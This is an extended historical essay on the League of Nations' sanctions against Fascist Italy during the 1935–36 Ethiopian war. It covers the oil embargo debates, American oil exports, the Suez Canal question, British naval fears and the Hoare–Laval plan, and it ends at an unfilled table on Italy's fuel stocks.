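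Britain's loss was small overall, at about £5.7 million, or what it exported in four and a half working days, but it fell heavily on the coal industry. British mines sent Italy 19,098 tons in December 1935, down from 420,373 tons a year earlier, according to the Evening Post's *Effect of Sanctions* (1936). Britain had not banned coal exports, but Italy could no longer pay for coal by selling goods to Britain, and Germany was ready to supply the coal instead.

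Proposal V was supposed to spread such losses more evenly. Members would switch their purchases from Italy to one another, and those that had lost Italian customers could ask the others to buy more from them. Some governments were lukewarm from the start. Canada replied that the suggestions suited countries with import quotas better than they suited Canada. In February 1936 a member of parliament asked Runciman whether Britain had arranged any trade to make up for its lost exports, and was told it had not (Hansard, 1936).

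## Why oil stayed off the list and the Suez Canal stayed open

An oil embargo or the closure of the Suez Canal to Italian ships could have directly hampered the Italian army in Ethiopia. League members argued about oil from November 1935 until the following spring but never acted. Closing the canal never reached the Co-ordination Committee's agenda.

### A promise with a condition

On 2 November 1935 Walter Riddell, Canada's delegate on the Committee of Eighteen, proposed that League members also stop selling Italy oil, coal, iron and steel. Within four days the committee had turned this into a conditional promise, according to the minutes reprinted by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs. Robert Coulondre of France pointed out that one country outside the League, plainly the United States, controlled a considerable part of the world's oil. He took the proposal to be a decision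 of principle that would come into force only when such countries joined in. The Soviet Union and Romania, both oil exporters, agreed with him. Under the final text, Proposal IV A, the embargo was to begin once "the conditions necessary to render this extension effective" existed.

Two delegates saw the danger in this. Suetens of Belgium warned that Italy, threatened with an embargo at some unknown date, would spend its remaining foreign currency on stockpiling. García Oldini of Chile thought outside countries would take the chance to win new customers, and wanted to find out their intentions before deciding anything. Coulondre preferred just to inform them of the decision, because he feared pressure would scare them off. The committee spent more time on Yugoslavia, which won an exemption for about 1,600 wagonloads a year of lignite, a low-grade coal that households near the Italian border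 burned for heating.

Coulondre also held oil to a stricter test than iron ore. He had accepted that the iron ore ban would only raise Italy's costs. An oil embargo by League members alone would have done the same, but for oil he insisted on control of the whole supply.

The Committee of Eighteen adopted Proposal IV A on 6 November. Riddell had acted without instructions, and on 2 December the Canadian government said the proposal had been his personal opinion.

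### Laval's postponement

The committee planned to meet on 29 November to consider a date for the embargo. Pierre Laval, the French prime minister and foreign minister, asked for a delay because of political trouble at home, and the meeting moved to 12 December. The British cabinet had approved oil sanctions in principle on 9 October, according to Ristuccia, but it went along with the delay. In the meantime, Italian diplomats warned Paris that an oil embargo could mean war, and Hoare and Laval agreed on their plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia. When the committee met, it postponed its decision on oil to wait for the outcome of the plan.

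The committee returned to the question of an oil embargo on 22 January 1936. By then public anger had driven Hoare from office, and Laval's government was falling. Ristuccia writes that the League abandoned Proposal IV A that month because it would probably be ineffective. But in its resolution the committee referred to the proposal and asked a group of experts whether an oil embargo would work.

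Observers in Geneva disagreed about what would follow. On 5 February a press report in Papers Past cited "authoritative quarters" who thought early oil sanctions were very likely. Gilbert, the American consul, reported on 6 February in *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State* that the "whole atmosphere" of his talk with a member of the British delegation suggested there would be no embargo. The delegate said the League might choose a distant date for the embargo and then cancel it when the date arrived, because it could not be effective. This was one man's private opinion, and the British cabinet had not yet decided, but it fits the committee's behaviour since November.

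### What the experts concluded

The experts sat from 3 to 12 February under a Mexican chairman, and came from eleven countries that produced, shipped or used oil. Venezuela, one of the two largest exporters in the world, sent only an observer. They took "effective" to mean that an embargo would reduce Italy's power to obtain all or most of the oil it needed, and they left the financial effects out of their study. They reached three main conclusions:

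- A universal embargo would become fully effective after three to three and a half months, about as long as Italy's stocks and the cargoes already at sea would last.
- An embargo by all members of the Co-ordination Committee would be effective if the United States held its exports to Italy to their normal level before 1935.
- An embargo by those members alone would only make oil more difficult and expensive for Italy to buy.

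From 1931 to 1934 the United States supplied only 6.6 per cent of Italy's oil, although it supplied nearly half of Italy's lubricating oil. The experts therefore thought it made little difference whether Washington banned oil exports to Italy or merely returned them to their normal level. They worried about how much more American firms could sell, since the firms had far more oil available for export than Italy was likely to need.

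Venezuela was another possible gap. It sent about 80 per cent of its oil for refining in the Dutch West Indies, where the Netherlands could control it, but could have shipped more of its crude elsewhere. Gilbert learned that the draft report had mentioned Venezuela's failure to apply the existing bans on Italian goods and on selected exports, and that the experts removed the reference when the Venezuelan observer objected.

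The experts also considered whether League members could stop the oil by controlling the tankers. If Italy had to fetch all its oil from the Gulf of Mexico, its own tankers could carry between 1.75 and 2 million tons a year, about half of what the country used. Italy would have to hire foreign ships for the rest.

| Tankers | Gross tons |
|---|---|
| Foreign tankers Italy would need | Just over 225,000 |
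| German tankers fit for the Atlantic | About 90,000 |
| American tankers outside the coastal trade | 300,000–500,000, depending on the season |
| Tankers laid up | About 340,000, half of them usable |
| Tankers under construction | About 435,000 |

(A gross ton measures a ship's enclosed space, so these figures do not show how much oil the ships could carry.)

German and American owners could thus meet Italy's needs. They could also replace the tankers they sent to Italy by hiring League members' tankers, which a ban would free from the Italian route. The experts recommended that any transport embargo stop members' tankers from sailing to Italy and forbid the sale of tankers to states outside the embargo. Even that embargo would only have made shipping harder and more expensive for Italy unless countries outside the League took part.

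A few days before the report came out, the Ashburton Guardian's *The Oil Sanctions* (1936) said that Italy had "ample tankers" to bring all the oil it needed from the United States. The report estimated that Italy's own tankers could carry only about half of that, but that Italy could probably hire enough tankers for the rest.

Because the experts had set aside the financial effects, their report did not settle whether an embargo by League members alone was worthwhile. More expensive oil would have drained Italy's reserves faster, and The Spectator's *The Oil Sanctions Report* observed that such an embargo would to that extent add to the existing pressure. A government could cite this effect if it wanted to act, or the experts' sentence about the United States if it wanted to wait.

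### American law and American oil

Before the war began, the US Congress passed the Neutrality Act, a joint resolution that became law on 31 August 1935. It required the president to ban arms exports to both sides once he found that a war existed. Franklin Roosevelt signed it, but criticised its mandatory embargo as potentially dangerous, according to *Neutrality—as of 1936 and 1937*, an article in an American political science journal. On 5 October 1935, two days after the invasion, he proclaimed the arms embargo and warned Americans that they would trade with either side at their own risk. The act did not cover oil or other raw materials, so it gave Roosevelt no power to impose an oil embargo, though Strang writes that it prohibited one.

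His government tried persuasion instead, in what became known as the moral embargo. In the U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State, November 15, 1935* (1935), Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, named oil, copper, trucks, tractors, scrap iron and scrap steel as "essential war materials" and said that the growing trade in them was "directly contrary" to American policy. A week later, Papers Past's *American Trade With Italy* reported that officials planned to keep a list of such goods but not to ban them. Italy protested anyway. In a note that ibiblio reproduces, its ambassador called Hull's statement an extension of the Neutrality Act, mainly at Italy's expense, and argued that the listed goods had many peaceful uses.

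American firms largely ignored the appeal, at least for the first few months. Hansard's *Italy and Abyssinia* gives American exports of crude oil and liquid oil products to Italy, in barrels of 42 American gallons:

| Month | 1934 | 1935 |
|---|---|---|
| August | 54,471 | 249,944 |
| September | 102,442 | 169,236 |
| October | 21,486 | 501,776 |
| November | 94,018 | 596,772 |
| December | 75,674 | 990,485 |
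| Total | 348,091 | 2,508,213 |

The total rose about sevenfold, though Strang says fivefold without giving the period. Exports to Italy's African colonies rose from 44 barrels in the last five months of 1934 to 221,643 in the same months of 1935. The December shipment to Italy was roughly 135,000 tons, nearly half of Italy's monthly consumption as estimated by the experts. The United States normally supplied a fifteenth of Italy's oil and was on the way to supplying half.

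British ministers later gave parliament figures for each product. The December figures are in Hansard, the January and February figures are in an answer of 27 April (Hansard, 1936), and the March figures are in an answer of 22 June (Hansard, 1936).

| Barrels exported to Italy | December 1935 | January 1936 | February 1936 | March 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | 598,718 | 117,013 | 411,134 | 86,481 |
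| Petrol | 184,678 | 203,301 | 59,997 | 79,467 |
| Kerosene | – | – | 1,988 | – |
| Gas and fuel oil | 129,591 | 185,262 | 555,632 | – |
| Lubricating oil | 77,498 | 67,306 | 30,105 | 4,707 |
| Total | 990,485 | 572,882 | 1,058,856 | 170,655 |

Oil exports peaked in February, while the experts were meeting and traders still had reason to expect an embargo. In March exports fell by 84 per cent, but were still more than double the monthly average of late 1934. The fall is hard to attribute to the moral embargo, because that had been in place since November. Full storage tanks, Italy's shortage of foreign currency and the fading threat of an embargo are all plausible causes.

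It is also unclear which firms sold Italy its oil. The economist Charles Kindleberger later wrote that the large oil companies stopped supplying Italy and that small ones hired tankers and made good profits. Ristuccia distrusts this account because Kindleberger gave no sources and wrongly believed that the League had imposed an oil embargo. By contrast, Felice Guarneri, who managed Italy's foreign trade, recalled in his memoirs that all the large companies operating in Italy promised to keep supplying it on normal terms, even if the League imposed an embargo.

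Early in 1936 Roosevelt's administration asked Congress for a new neutrality bill that would have let the president limit exports of war materials to their normal peacetime level. This was almost exactly the condition the League's experts set in February. Supporters of the League were hopeful. *The Oil Embargo*, a press summary of 6 January on Papers Past, quoted a London newspaper's view that if Congress acted, League members that had condemned Italy "cannot do less".

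Some senators opposed the bill because they wanted to keep the old right of neutrals to trade in wartime, others because they did not trust the president with so much discretion. Italian-American groups also lobbied hard against it. Long (1936) reported in *The Ambassador in Italy (Long) to the Secretary of State* that an Italian foreign ministry spokesman was already welcoming changes to the bill by 13 January. The bill had failed by mid-February. Congress extended the 1935 act for another year with amendments, none of which gave the president power over oil, and Roosevelt signed the extension on 29 February.

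The League and the United States had each been waiting for the other to act. In January a French official told the American embassy in Paris that the League would do little until Congress had settled the new law, according to a summary by the Office of the Historian. The experts then reported that success depended on the United States. *America and Oil Sanctions*, in Papers Past, quotes one American comment that the report "merely passes the buck back to America". Roosevelt's government also had to avoid looking as if it was taking orders from the League. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* records that the Italian ambassador had already complained to Hull about reports connecting Washington with the sanctions.

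Ristuccia believes that Britain and France could have brought the United States into an oil embargo if they had wanted to, but he calls this a personal opinion. An embargo already in force might have helped Roosevelt in Congress, since American firms would then have been openly defeating it. But it might equally have confirmed isolationists' fears that the League was drawing their country into a war.

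### Eden's offer of 2 March

Anthony Eden, who had succeeded Hoare as foreign secretary, seemed in no hurry to sanction oil. On 24 February he told the House of Commons that oil was "a sanction like any other" and that the existing measures would have an important influence in time. TWL Ethiopia's *Anglo-French Diplomacy, and the Initial Italo-Ethiopian Campaign of 1935-6* calls the remark inane and concludes that Eden's policy differed little from Hoare's.

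But a week later, on 2 March, Eden told the Committee of Eighteen that Britain favoured an oil embargo and would join one soon if the other League members that supplied or shipped oil did the same. He no longer required the United States to take part, a condition that had held up the proposal since November. Ristuccia attributes the failure of this offer to fierce opposition inside both the British and the French cabinets. The British cabinet was divided, but it had authorised Eden's statement on 26 February, and the immediate obstacle was France.

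The New Zealand Herald's *Oil Sanctions* (1936) predicted on 15 February that France would not object to oil sanctions, since its new foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, had explained that his country was not directly concerned with producing or transporting oil. But on 2 March Flandin asked the League to try conciliation once more before deciding, which surprised people who had expected more from the government that replaced Laval's. The next day the Committee of Thirteen, which consisted of every Council member except Italy and Ethiopia, appealed to both sides to negotiate.

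Germany moved troops into the Rhineland on 7 March, before the appeal had produced any talks, and France now wanted Italian support more than ever. No one formally withdrew the oil proposal. When members of parliament asked about it on 6 April, Eden referred them to an earlier answer that the Committee of Eighteen's next steps would depend largely on the Committee of Thirteen, according to Hansard (1936). The conciliation effort failed later that month, when the Italian army was close to Addis Ababa.

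### The law of the Suez Canal

Nearly all of Italy's troops and supplies for the war passed through the Suez Canal, because the voyage round Africa was several times as long. Britain had the means to stop them, with troops in Egypt and a fleet at Alexandria.

The main legal objection to closing the canal was the Constantinople Convention of 1888, which Britain, France, Italy and six other powers had signed. It kept the canal open to all countries' merchant ships and warships, in war and peace, and ruled out blockade. Lawyers who favoured closure relied on Article 20 of the Covenant, in which League members agreed that the Covenant cancelled any conflicting obligations among themselves. They argued that Italy therefore could not use the 1888 convention to escape Article 16.

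The argument for closing the canal had weaknesses. Germany had also signed the convention and was no longer a League member, so the Covenant could not take away its right to object. Egypt, whose territory the canal crossed, had never joined the League, although this mattered less in practice because British officials said they could make Egypt behave like a member. Closing the canal by force was also more a military measure than an economic one, and members had no duty to take military measures. On the other hand, Britain had got round the convention in the First World War by seizing enemy ships just outside the canal's waters. The law therefore gave governments an excuse for keeping the canal open but was probably not the deciding reason.

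The Suez Canal Company, which ran the canal from Paris, charged ships by tonnage and by the number of passengers, including soldiers. Italy's build-up therefore brought the company extra income, and many people found this profit from the invasion distasteful. The British government owned about 44 per cent of the shares. But the company's concession required it to treat all ships alike, and it had no navy to turn troopships back. Only governments could close the canal, and the tolls were trivial compared with the cost of a war.

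British ministers believed that closing the Suez Canal would mean war. An oil embargo would have left Mussolini some months to find other supplies or negotiate. Closing the canal would have immediately cut off his army of several hundred thousand men, forcing him to fight or abandon them. Ristuccia quotes the historian Esmonde Robertson's account that the Admiralty expected military measures of this kind to force Italy to submit, but that Hoare and Laval absolutely ruled them out because of the risk of war. According to TWL Ethiopia, Roosevelt later said that Italy "would have been balked" if Britain had closed the canal. He was probably right, but the United States would have taken none of the risk.

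Italy sent much of its army through the canal between February and September 1935, before it had broken the Covenant by going to war. Article 16 therefore gave no basis for closing the canal in those months.

### The fear of a "mad dog" attack

Ministers in London worried that Mussolini might attack British forces in a "mad dog" act, even though Italy would eventually lose the war. The likely targets were the fleet, Malta and Egypt. Smith finds that ministers took the danger very seriously, especially if the League extended sanctions to oil.

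Italian officials encouraged this fear. The spokesman Long quoted in January 1936 said an oil embargo would "extend sanctions from the economic to the military sphere". Italy had also reinforced Libya, and Britain strengthened its forces in neighbouring Egypt. Hugh Wilson, the American representative in Geneva, recalled hearing "time and again" that sanctions must not push Italy into attacking the countries that imposed them.

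The Admiralty expected to defeat Italy, but Ernle Chatfield, the head of the navy, feared that even a successful war would sink or damage ships that Britain needed to face Japan and Germany. Large warships took years to replace. Air attack was the most immediate danger. Malta, the fleet's main base, was within easy reach of bombers in Sicily and had few anti-aircraft guns, so the navy moved most of its ships to Alexandria before the invasion. Anti-aircraft ammunition was short, and Alexandria had no dock that could repair a battleship. Governments had not found the money to correct such weaknesses during the Depression, and the Navy Records Society's *The Mediterranean Fleet, 1930-1939* says that the problem became critical in 1935.

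Britain needed French help because of the shortage of docks. Damaged ships would have to use Toulon in southern France or Bizerta in Tunisia, and French aircraft could threaten northern Italy. In September 1935 Britain asked whether France would support it if Italy attacked. Laval's replies in October were slow and heavily qualified, and military talks made little progress that autumn. Smith concludes that British ministers learned that fifty votes in Geneva would not get the fleet military support.

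Britain's position improved over the winter. In January 1936 the American ambassador in London described fleet movements in the Mediterranean as the first signs of Anglo-French naval co-operation. Eden told parliament in February that Britain, France, Greece, Turkey, Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Spain agreed on what Article 16 required of members if one of them came under attack. The agreement put no ships at Britain's disposal, but it made it less likely that Britain would have to fight Italy alone. Fear of an Italian attack therefore explains British caution in November and December better than it explains the failure to agree on oil in March.

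Some British officers thought even the earlier fear was excessive. Admiral William Fisher, who commanded the Mediterranean Fleet, thought the military chiefs in London were too pessimistic and was confident of beating the Italians. The naval historian Arthur Marder later took a similar view of the fleet's chances. Italy had no aircraft carriers, and its few battleships were old. Italian commanders were also alarmed, and Marshal Pietro Badoglio, the chief of the general staff, warned Mussolini in 1935 that a war with Britain would be a disaster. But the British cabinet could not be sure that Mussolini would listen, and in January 1936 the American naval attaché in Rome reported that the Italian fleet was highly efficient.

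Smith also argues, against the critics, that even if ministers exaggerated the danger, Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin was right that anyone who carried sanctions to their logical conclusion had to be willing to face war. Most of the other League members had no forces in the Mediterranean and could vote for an oil embargo at little risk. Mussolini had good reason to think his threats would work, because his agents were stealing papers from the British embassy in Rome and he knew how much the cabinet wanted to avoid a fight.

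## The Hoare–Laval plan and the wish to keep Italy against Germany

Besides fearing a war with Italy, Britain and France wanted the Italian army on their side against Germany. So they kept trying to appease Mussolini, even while they and the other League members were imposing sanctions on Italy. In December 1935 they offered him a large part of Ethiopia.

### Austria and the Rome accords

Italy had shown its value against Germany in July 1934, when Austrian Nazis murdered the Austrian chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, in a failed coup. Hitler wanted to unite Austria with Germany. Mussolini did not want a German army on his northern border, so he sent four divisions there. No other great power moved troops. Italy had also guaranteed France's border with Germany at Locarno. In a war, a friendly Italy would let France move men from the Alps to the Rhine.

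Laval, then the French foreign minister, went to Rome to build on this common interest, and on 7 January 1935 he and Mussolini signed accords. France promised Italy a stretch of desert south of Libya and a small piece of French Somaliland, and the two governments agreed to consult if anyone threatened Austria. France also gave up pursuing its economic interests in most of Ethiopia. *L'occasione per tornare una grande potenza*, an Italian historical study, regards this "désistement" (withdrawal) as a formula that concealed a free hand for Italy.

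Historians still argue about whether Laval knowingly approved an invasion. He always said that he had conceded only economic freedom, and he and Mussolini kept no formal record of their final meeting. In *Imperial Dreams* (2001), Strang concludes from Italian records of the first two meetings that Laval very probably did approve one, to bring Italy into a front against Germany. Mussolini had secretly ordered preparations for the conquest on 30 December, a week before the accords, so at most Laval removed his fear that France would interfere.

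### Stresa and the naval agreement

On 16 March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany would have a conscript army far larger than the peace treaty allowed. The leaders of Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa, in northern Italy, from 11 to 14 April to decide on a response. Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, described the results to parliament (Hansard, 1935). The three governments regretted Germany's action and repeated their support for Austrian independence, and Britain and Italy reaffirmed their Locarno guarantee. MacDonald stressed that Britain had taken on no new commitments, and he did not mention Africa.

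The final declaration opposed only treaty-breaking that might endanger the peace "of Europe". One story says that Mussolini had these words added to exclude Africa, but he may have invented the story himself. Officials discussed Ethiopia on the sidelines, and the British thought they had made their objections clear. But British ministers did not press the matter with Mussolini, and he took this as consent. The ministers knew what he was preparing, because Italian troops had been sailing to East Africa since February.

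The League Council met the next day to consider Germany's rearmament. Ethiopia asked the Council to take up its case at the same session, according to Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, but the Council left it until May. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, repeated the Stresa formula about European peace. The Council then set up a committee to plan economic measures against future treaty-breakers. A press report in Papers Past shows that Italy was one of the committee's thirteen members.

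Britain itself weakened the Stresa Front on 18 June by signing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement without the consent of France or Italy. The agreement let Germany build a fleet up to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's, far beyond the limits in the peace treaty. British ministers reasoned that Germany would build ships anyway and that a limit was better than none. The agreement made British appeals to the sanctity of treaties less convincing. Mussolini had already been preparing to attack Ethiopia for months, which counts against accounts suggesting that the agreement freed him to do so.

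### The Peace Ballot and the election

Britain had little interest of its own in defending Ethiopia; Holt, in *‘No more Hoares to Paris’*, mentions the lake that fed the Blue Nile and some concern about trade. The pressure to act came largely from the public. Between November 1934 and June 1935, volunteers from the League of Nations Union and allied societies took a questionnaire known as the Peace Ballot to households across the country, and more than 11 million people answered. The last question asked whether other nations should combine to stop an aggressor by economic measures and, if necessary, by military ones. In later totals that Papers Past reproduces, 10,027,608 said yes to economic measures and 6,784,368 to military ones.

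Support for military measures could look either overwhelming or merely solid, depending on how one treated the people who left that part blank. Ashley, in *The Results of the Ballot*, calculated the shares from nearly complete returns:

| Measures against an aggressor | Yes, as a share of yes and no answers | Yes, as a share of all ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 94.1% | 86.8% |
| Military | 74.2% | 58.6% |

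In July a member of parliament told Stanley Baldwin, who had succeeded MacDonald as prime minister, that three voters in four supported military sanctions. Baldwin used the other calculation, replying that some 6¾ million out of about 11½ million had said yes (Hansard, 1935). Neither figure measured how many people would accept a war with Italy. The form contained no mention that economic measures might lead to one, and people who cared about the League were probably the most likely to fill it in.

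Samuel Hoare, the new foreign secretary, told the Assembly on 11 September that Britain stood for "steady collective resistance to all acts of unprovoked aggression". Smith credits this speech with rallying the League to united action. But the day before the speech, Hoare and Laval had privately agreed to avoid any step that might lead to war with Italy.

The government's manifesto for the 14 November election promised "no wavering" over Italy and Abyssinia. Labour and Liberal speakers warned that the government would use a new majority to buy off the Italians, which Conservative candidates denied on every platform. The Conservative Cuthbert Headlam recalled these denials in a letter to *The Times*, which the Labour leader, Clement Attlee, read to parliament in December (Hansard, *League of Nations and Abyssinia*). The government won easily, and Hoare was in Paris just over three weeks after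 the election.

### The terms

Maurice Peterson of the Foreign Office had been negotiating in Paris for about ten days and had reached a deadlock when Hoare stopped there on 7 December, on his way to a holiday in Switzerland. Hoare again asked whether France would support Britain if Italy attacked it. Laval had promised this support, but he admitted that French suspicion of Britain might prevent his government from mobilising. *Letter from John W. Dulanty to Joseph P. Walshe* (Dulanty, 1935), a report to the Irish government, records that Peterson said in a briefing on 10 December that Britain would have offered Italy less if it had felt surer of the French.

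The plan began with what were described as exchanges of territory. Italy would receive eastern Tigre, including Adowa, where it was defeated in 1896, as well as land in the Danakil and Ogaden regions along the borders of its colonies. Ethiopia would keep the holy city of Aksum, which Italian troops would have to leave. In return for its losses, Ethiopia would get the Eritrean port of Assab and a corridor to it.

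Italy would also get a zone of "economic expansion and settlement" in southern Ethiopia, below the eighth parallel. The zone would remain under the emperor's sovereignty, but an Italian company could own all its unoccupied land and hold a monopoly over its mines and forests. League advisers would supervise the local administration, and Italians would have the largest share of the posts. Dulanty put the zone at rather more than a third of Ethiopia. Holt's figure of two-thirds of the country under Italian control presumably includes the land Ethiopia would cede.

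Attlee thought the plan looked very like the terms that Mussolini had put forward on 16 October, which he knew from press reports.

| | Mussolini's terms, October 1935 | Hoare–Laval plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tigre | Recognition of Italian sovereignty | Eastern part to Italy |
| Regions outside the Amhara heartland, many of them recent Ethiopian conquests | Italian control of all or part, under a mandate | Border areas ceded; Italian monopoly in the south |
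| Ethiopia's central government | Control of its armaments | League advisers, possibly including Italians |
| Access to the sea | Possible use of Assab | Assab and a corridor, with full sovereignty |

In his resignation speech, shortly before Attlee spoke, Hoare had instead compared the plan with Mussolini's much larger demands of that summer (Hansard, 1935). Mussolini had then wanted to annex all the regions that Ethiopia had conquered and to control the rest, and he had threatened to wipe the country off the map if he had to fight for it. The plan fell well short of that, but it conceded much of what he asked for in October. *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* points to an older model, the 1906 convention in which Britain, France and Italy recognised one another's interests in the country.

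### The leak and two resignations

The terms reached the French press almost at once. The British cabinet endorsed the plan, but ministers criticised it strongly and were not unanimous, according to the Evening Post's *Not All Endorsed* (1935). France wanted to send Mussolini the full terms and the emperor only a sketch, but the cabinet insisted that both receive a full statement. France also wanted Britain to agree to drop oil sanctions if Italy accepted the plan and Ethiopia refused it, an outcome Peterson thought probable. This would have let Italy escape the embargo by accepting the plan, even if no peace followed, and the cabinet would not agree.

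British voters were furious, including many who had just supported the government. Attlee read out letters from lifelong Conservatives who said they were ashamed of their vote. He called the plan the surrender of "half an Empire in exchange for a corridor for camels". *The Times* had used "a corridor for camels" as a headline after reports that Ethiopia would not be allowed to build a railway to Assab. Hoare denied that he and Laval had discussed this restriction. Austen Chamberlain, a former foreign secretary and the most respected Conservative voice on the subject, told his colleagues that gentlemen did not behave that way.

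On 18 December Anthony Eden told the League Council that Britain would not pursue the plan unless Italy, Ethiopia and the League all accepted it. Ethiopia's delegate, Wolde Mariam, said that his country asked others only to help it acquire modern arms, not to shed blood for it. Hoare resigned that evening, a day before he was due to defend the plan in parliament, as Papers Past's *Sir Samuel Hoare* reported. Mussolini had still not formally answered the proposal. Attlee asked why Hoare alone should go when the whole cabinet had approved the terms, but the government comfortably survived the vote.

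Laval lasted a month longer. He won a vote in the French Chamber on 28 December by 296 to 276, then resigned on 22 January 1936 after ministers from the Radical party deserted him.

### Oil and the Rhineland

The plan failed, but it gained time for Italy. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, was in Paris with Hoare and explained the tactics to an American diplomat. According to *The Ambassador in France (Straus) to the Secretary of State*, Britain and France would tell Mussolini that the decision on oil due on 12 December would be postponed if he accepted the plan as a basis for talks. Vansittart thought sanctions were already hurting Italy and that Mussolini was close to realising that "the game was nearly up". The Committee of Eighteen postponed the decision, although Mussolini had not agreed to this condition.

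In early March Eden came out in favour of an oil embargo, but concern about Germany delayed it again. Flandin, the French foreign minister, expected Germany to send troops into the Rhineland, which the Locarno treaty forbade. He feared that an embargo would drive Italy to abandon its Locarno guarantee, and he privately asked Eden to promise that Britain would support France in the Rhineland even without Italy. Britain had sought a similar promise from France over the Mediterranean in the autumn. This time the British hesitated, and the cabinet had still not given the promise when German troops entered the Rhineland on 7 March.

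After that, France was even less willing to tighten sanctions. It wanted action against Germany, but Britain opposed this and Italy would not join while under sanctions itself. French ministers saw little reason to antagonise Italy over Africa when Britain would not help them enforce a treaty on their own border.

### The arguments over the plan

Defenders of the plan start from the danger of Germany. Even Austen Chamberlain, who had condemned the terms, called the war in Africa "a side-issue" in 1936 (quoted in Farrell 2025, *An Infinite Scorn*). The historian Correlli Barnett argues that a hostile Italy would lie across Britain's main sea route to the East, with Germany threatening one end and Japan the other. Hoare complained that no League member except Britain had moved a ship, an aircraft or a man to prepare for an Italian attack.

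Hoare also said he was thinking of Ethiopia. He was "terrified" that Britain would encourage it to expect more than the League could deliver, and that Italy would then destroy it altogether. Within five months Italy had occupied the capital and annexed the country. The historian A. J. P. Taylor later called the plan perfectly sensible, because it would have ended the war and left Ethiopia smaller but easier to govern.

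This case depends on Italy keeping the bargain. The plan would have given Italy officials inside the Ethiopian administration and a frontier deeper in the highlands. If Italy had then broken the agreement, Britain and France were unlikely to risk war to enforce it, since they would not risk war to enforce the Covenant. Ethiopia might also have refused the plan. The emperor had once offered the Ogaden in exchange for a port, but officials in Addis Ababa thought it very unlikely that he would give up any of Tigre. His armies were still undefeated in December, and he could not know how quickly they would collapse.

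Attlee objected mainly that the plan rewarded the aggressor at the victim's expense. If the League could carve up one weak member under threat, he said, no small state in central Europe could feel safe. Smith calls British policy a "dual policy" of trying to satisfy Italy while upholding the Covenant, in the hope that Mussolini would settle for a modest gain. Farrell argues that confronting and appeasing Italy were incompatible, so Britain and France failed at both.

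Farrell's criticism goes a little too far, because a government that uses pressure also has to say what would end it. League members had themselves welcomed a search for terms in November, at the Belgian prime minister's suggestion. The main problem was that Mussolini received a better offer after going to war and suffering three weeks of sanctions. Vansittart described the December plan as an enlargement of the offer made in August, before the invasion.

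### Could Italy have been kept?

The dates partly support the view that sanctions drove Mussolini towards Hitler. In 1935 the two were still rivals over Austria, and Germany secretly helped Ethiopia to buy arms. Mussolini began to court Hitler in earnest that winter, after the Hoare–Laval plan had collapsed and while oil sanctions were still possible. On 6 January 1936 he told the German ambassador, Ulrich von Hassell, that he would not object if Austria became a German satellite, provided it stayed formally independent. On 22 February he indicated that Italy would not act against Germany if Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland.

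In March, France was therefore protecting a guarantee that Mussolini had already given up. He may have been using Austria as a bargaining chip even earlier. *Letter from Michael MacWhite to Joseph P. Walshe* (1935) reported that American officials believed Mussolini had moved a few battalions from the Austrian border to the French one. The French did not expect him to attack, but they worried that he was opening Austria to Germany. This was second-hand information from Washington, but it fits what Mussolini told Hassell two weeks later.

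Italy had suffered only mild sanctions by then, and Britain and France had just offered it much of Ethiopia. A partner that would give up Austria in these circumstances was not very reliable. The war also made Italy less useful as an ally, whatever the League did, because several hundred thousand of its soldiers were in Africa instead of near the Austrian border. Concessions after the conquest did not win Mussolini back either. The sanctions ended in July 1936 and Britain recognised the Italian empire in 1938, but Italy fought alongside Germany in Spain and let Hitler annex Austria in March 1938.

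Giving Mussolini a completely free hand from the start might still have kept Italy aligned against Germany. Farrell considers this a real possibility, but he also thinks that forcing Italy to back down might have deterred Hitler, and he admits that both are speculation. To give Mussolini a free hand, Britain would have had to block action at Geneva within months of the Peace Ballot, and ministers did not believe they could do that and win an election. Even then, they might have gained only a few years, because Mussolini also wanted to dominate the Mediterranean, which he could do only at the expense of Britain and France.

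## Could stronger sanctions have stopped Mussolini?

An oil embargo or closure of the Suez Canal could have failed by doing Italy little harm, by harming it only after the Ethiopian armies had collapsed, or by leading Mussolini to attack Britain instead of giving in. Many claims that stronger sanctions would have saved Ethiopia address only the first possibility.

### Walters, Mussolini and the "within a week" remark

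F. P. Walters, a former deputy secretary-general of the League, made the best-known case for an oil embargo in his 1952 history of the organisation. The Italians were using aircraft, tanks and lorries against men who moved on foot, and Walters thought that without oil they would have had "no choice but to retreat". A 1983 book on sanctions by M. S. Daoudi and M. S. Dajani contains almost the same sentence, as Ristuccia found. During the crisis, a British member of parliament argued that oil was the only sanction that would directly affect the fighting, and that the United States would co-operate only if the League acted first (Hansard).

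Mussolini himself seems to support Walters. In 1938 he reportedly told Hitler that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw from Ethiopia "within a week". The remark comes from the memoirs of Paul Schmidt, Hitler's interpreter, who was in a good position to hear such things but published them in 1949, when both dictators were dead. Mussolini also had reasons to exaggerate, because he wanted to impress Hitler and the story made him look daring and Britain and France look timid. The remark can't be literally true, because Italy had months of fuel in store.

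The remark is better evidence that Mussolini feared an embargo. According to TWL Ethiopia, Baron Aloisi, his delegate at the League, later admitted that Mussolini had been "extremely nervous" about oil. At the end of November 1935 Mussolini warned Laval that Italy would regard an embargo as "an unfriendly act". His government played down the danger in public, and in January 1936 Long quoted a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that Italy could meet all its needs "with or without oil sanctions". Italy had reason to make an embargo look both dangerous and pointless, so neither the warning nor the spokesman's claim is a reliable guide to how much oil it had.

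### How long the fuel would have lasted

The League's oil experts estimated that Italy had 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes of oil products in store at the end of 1935, and that its forces in the war zone used 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month. At that rate, the stocks would have lasted 23 to 40 months. The Italian army reached Addis Ababa about four months after the date of the estimate.

But the whole country used about 3.5 million tonnes in 1935, or roughly 290,000 a month, so the army in Africa used no more than a tenth of that. At the national rate, the stocks would have run out in less than three months, so how long Italy could have held out depended on how much fuel Mussolini was willing to take from everyone else. The figures in the table are for a case in which no new oil arrived after the end of 1935 and the war zone used 25,000 tonnes a month.

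| Use outside the war zone | Total monthly use (tonnes) | How long the stocks would last |
|---|---|---|
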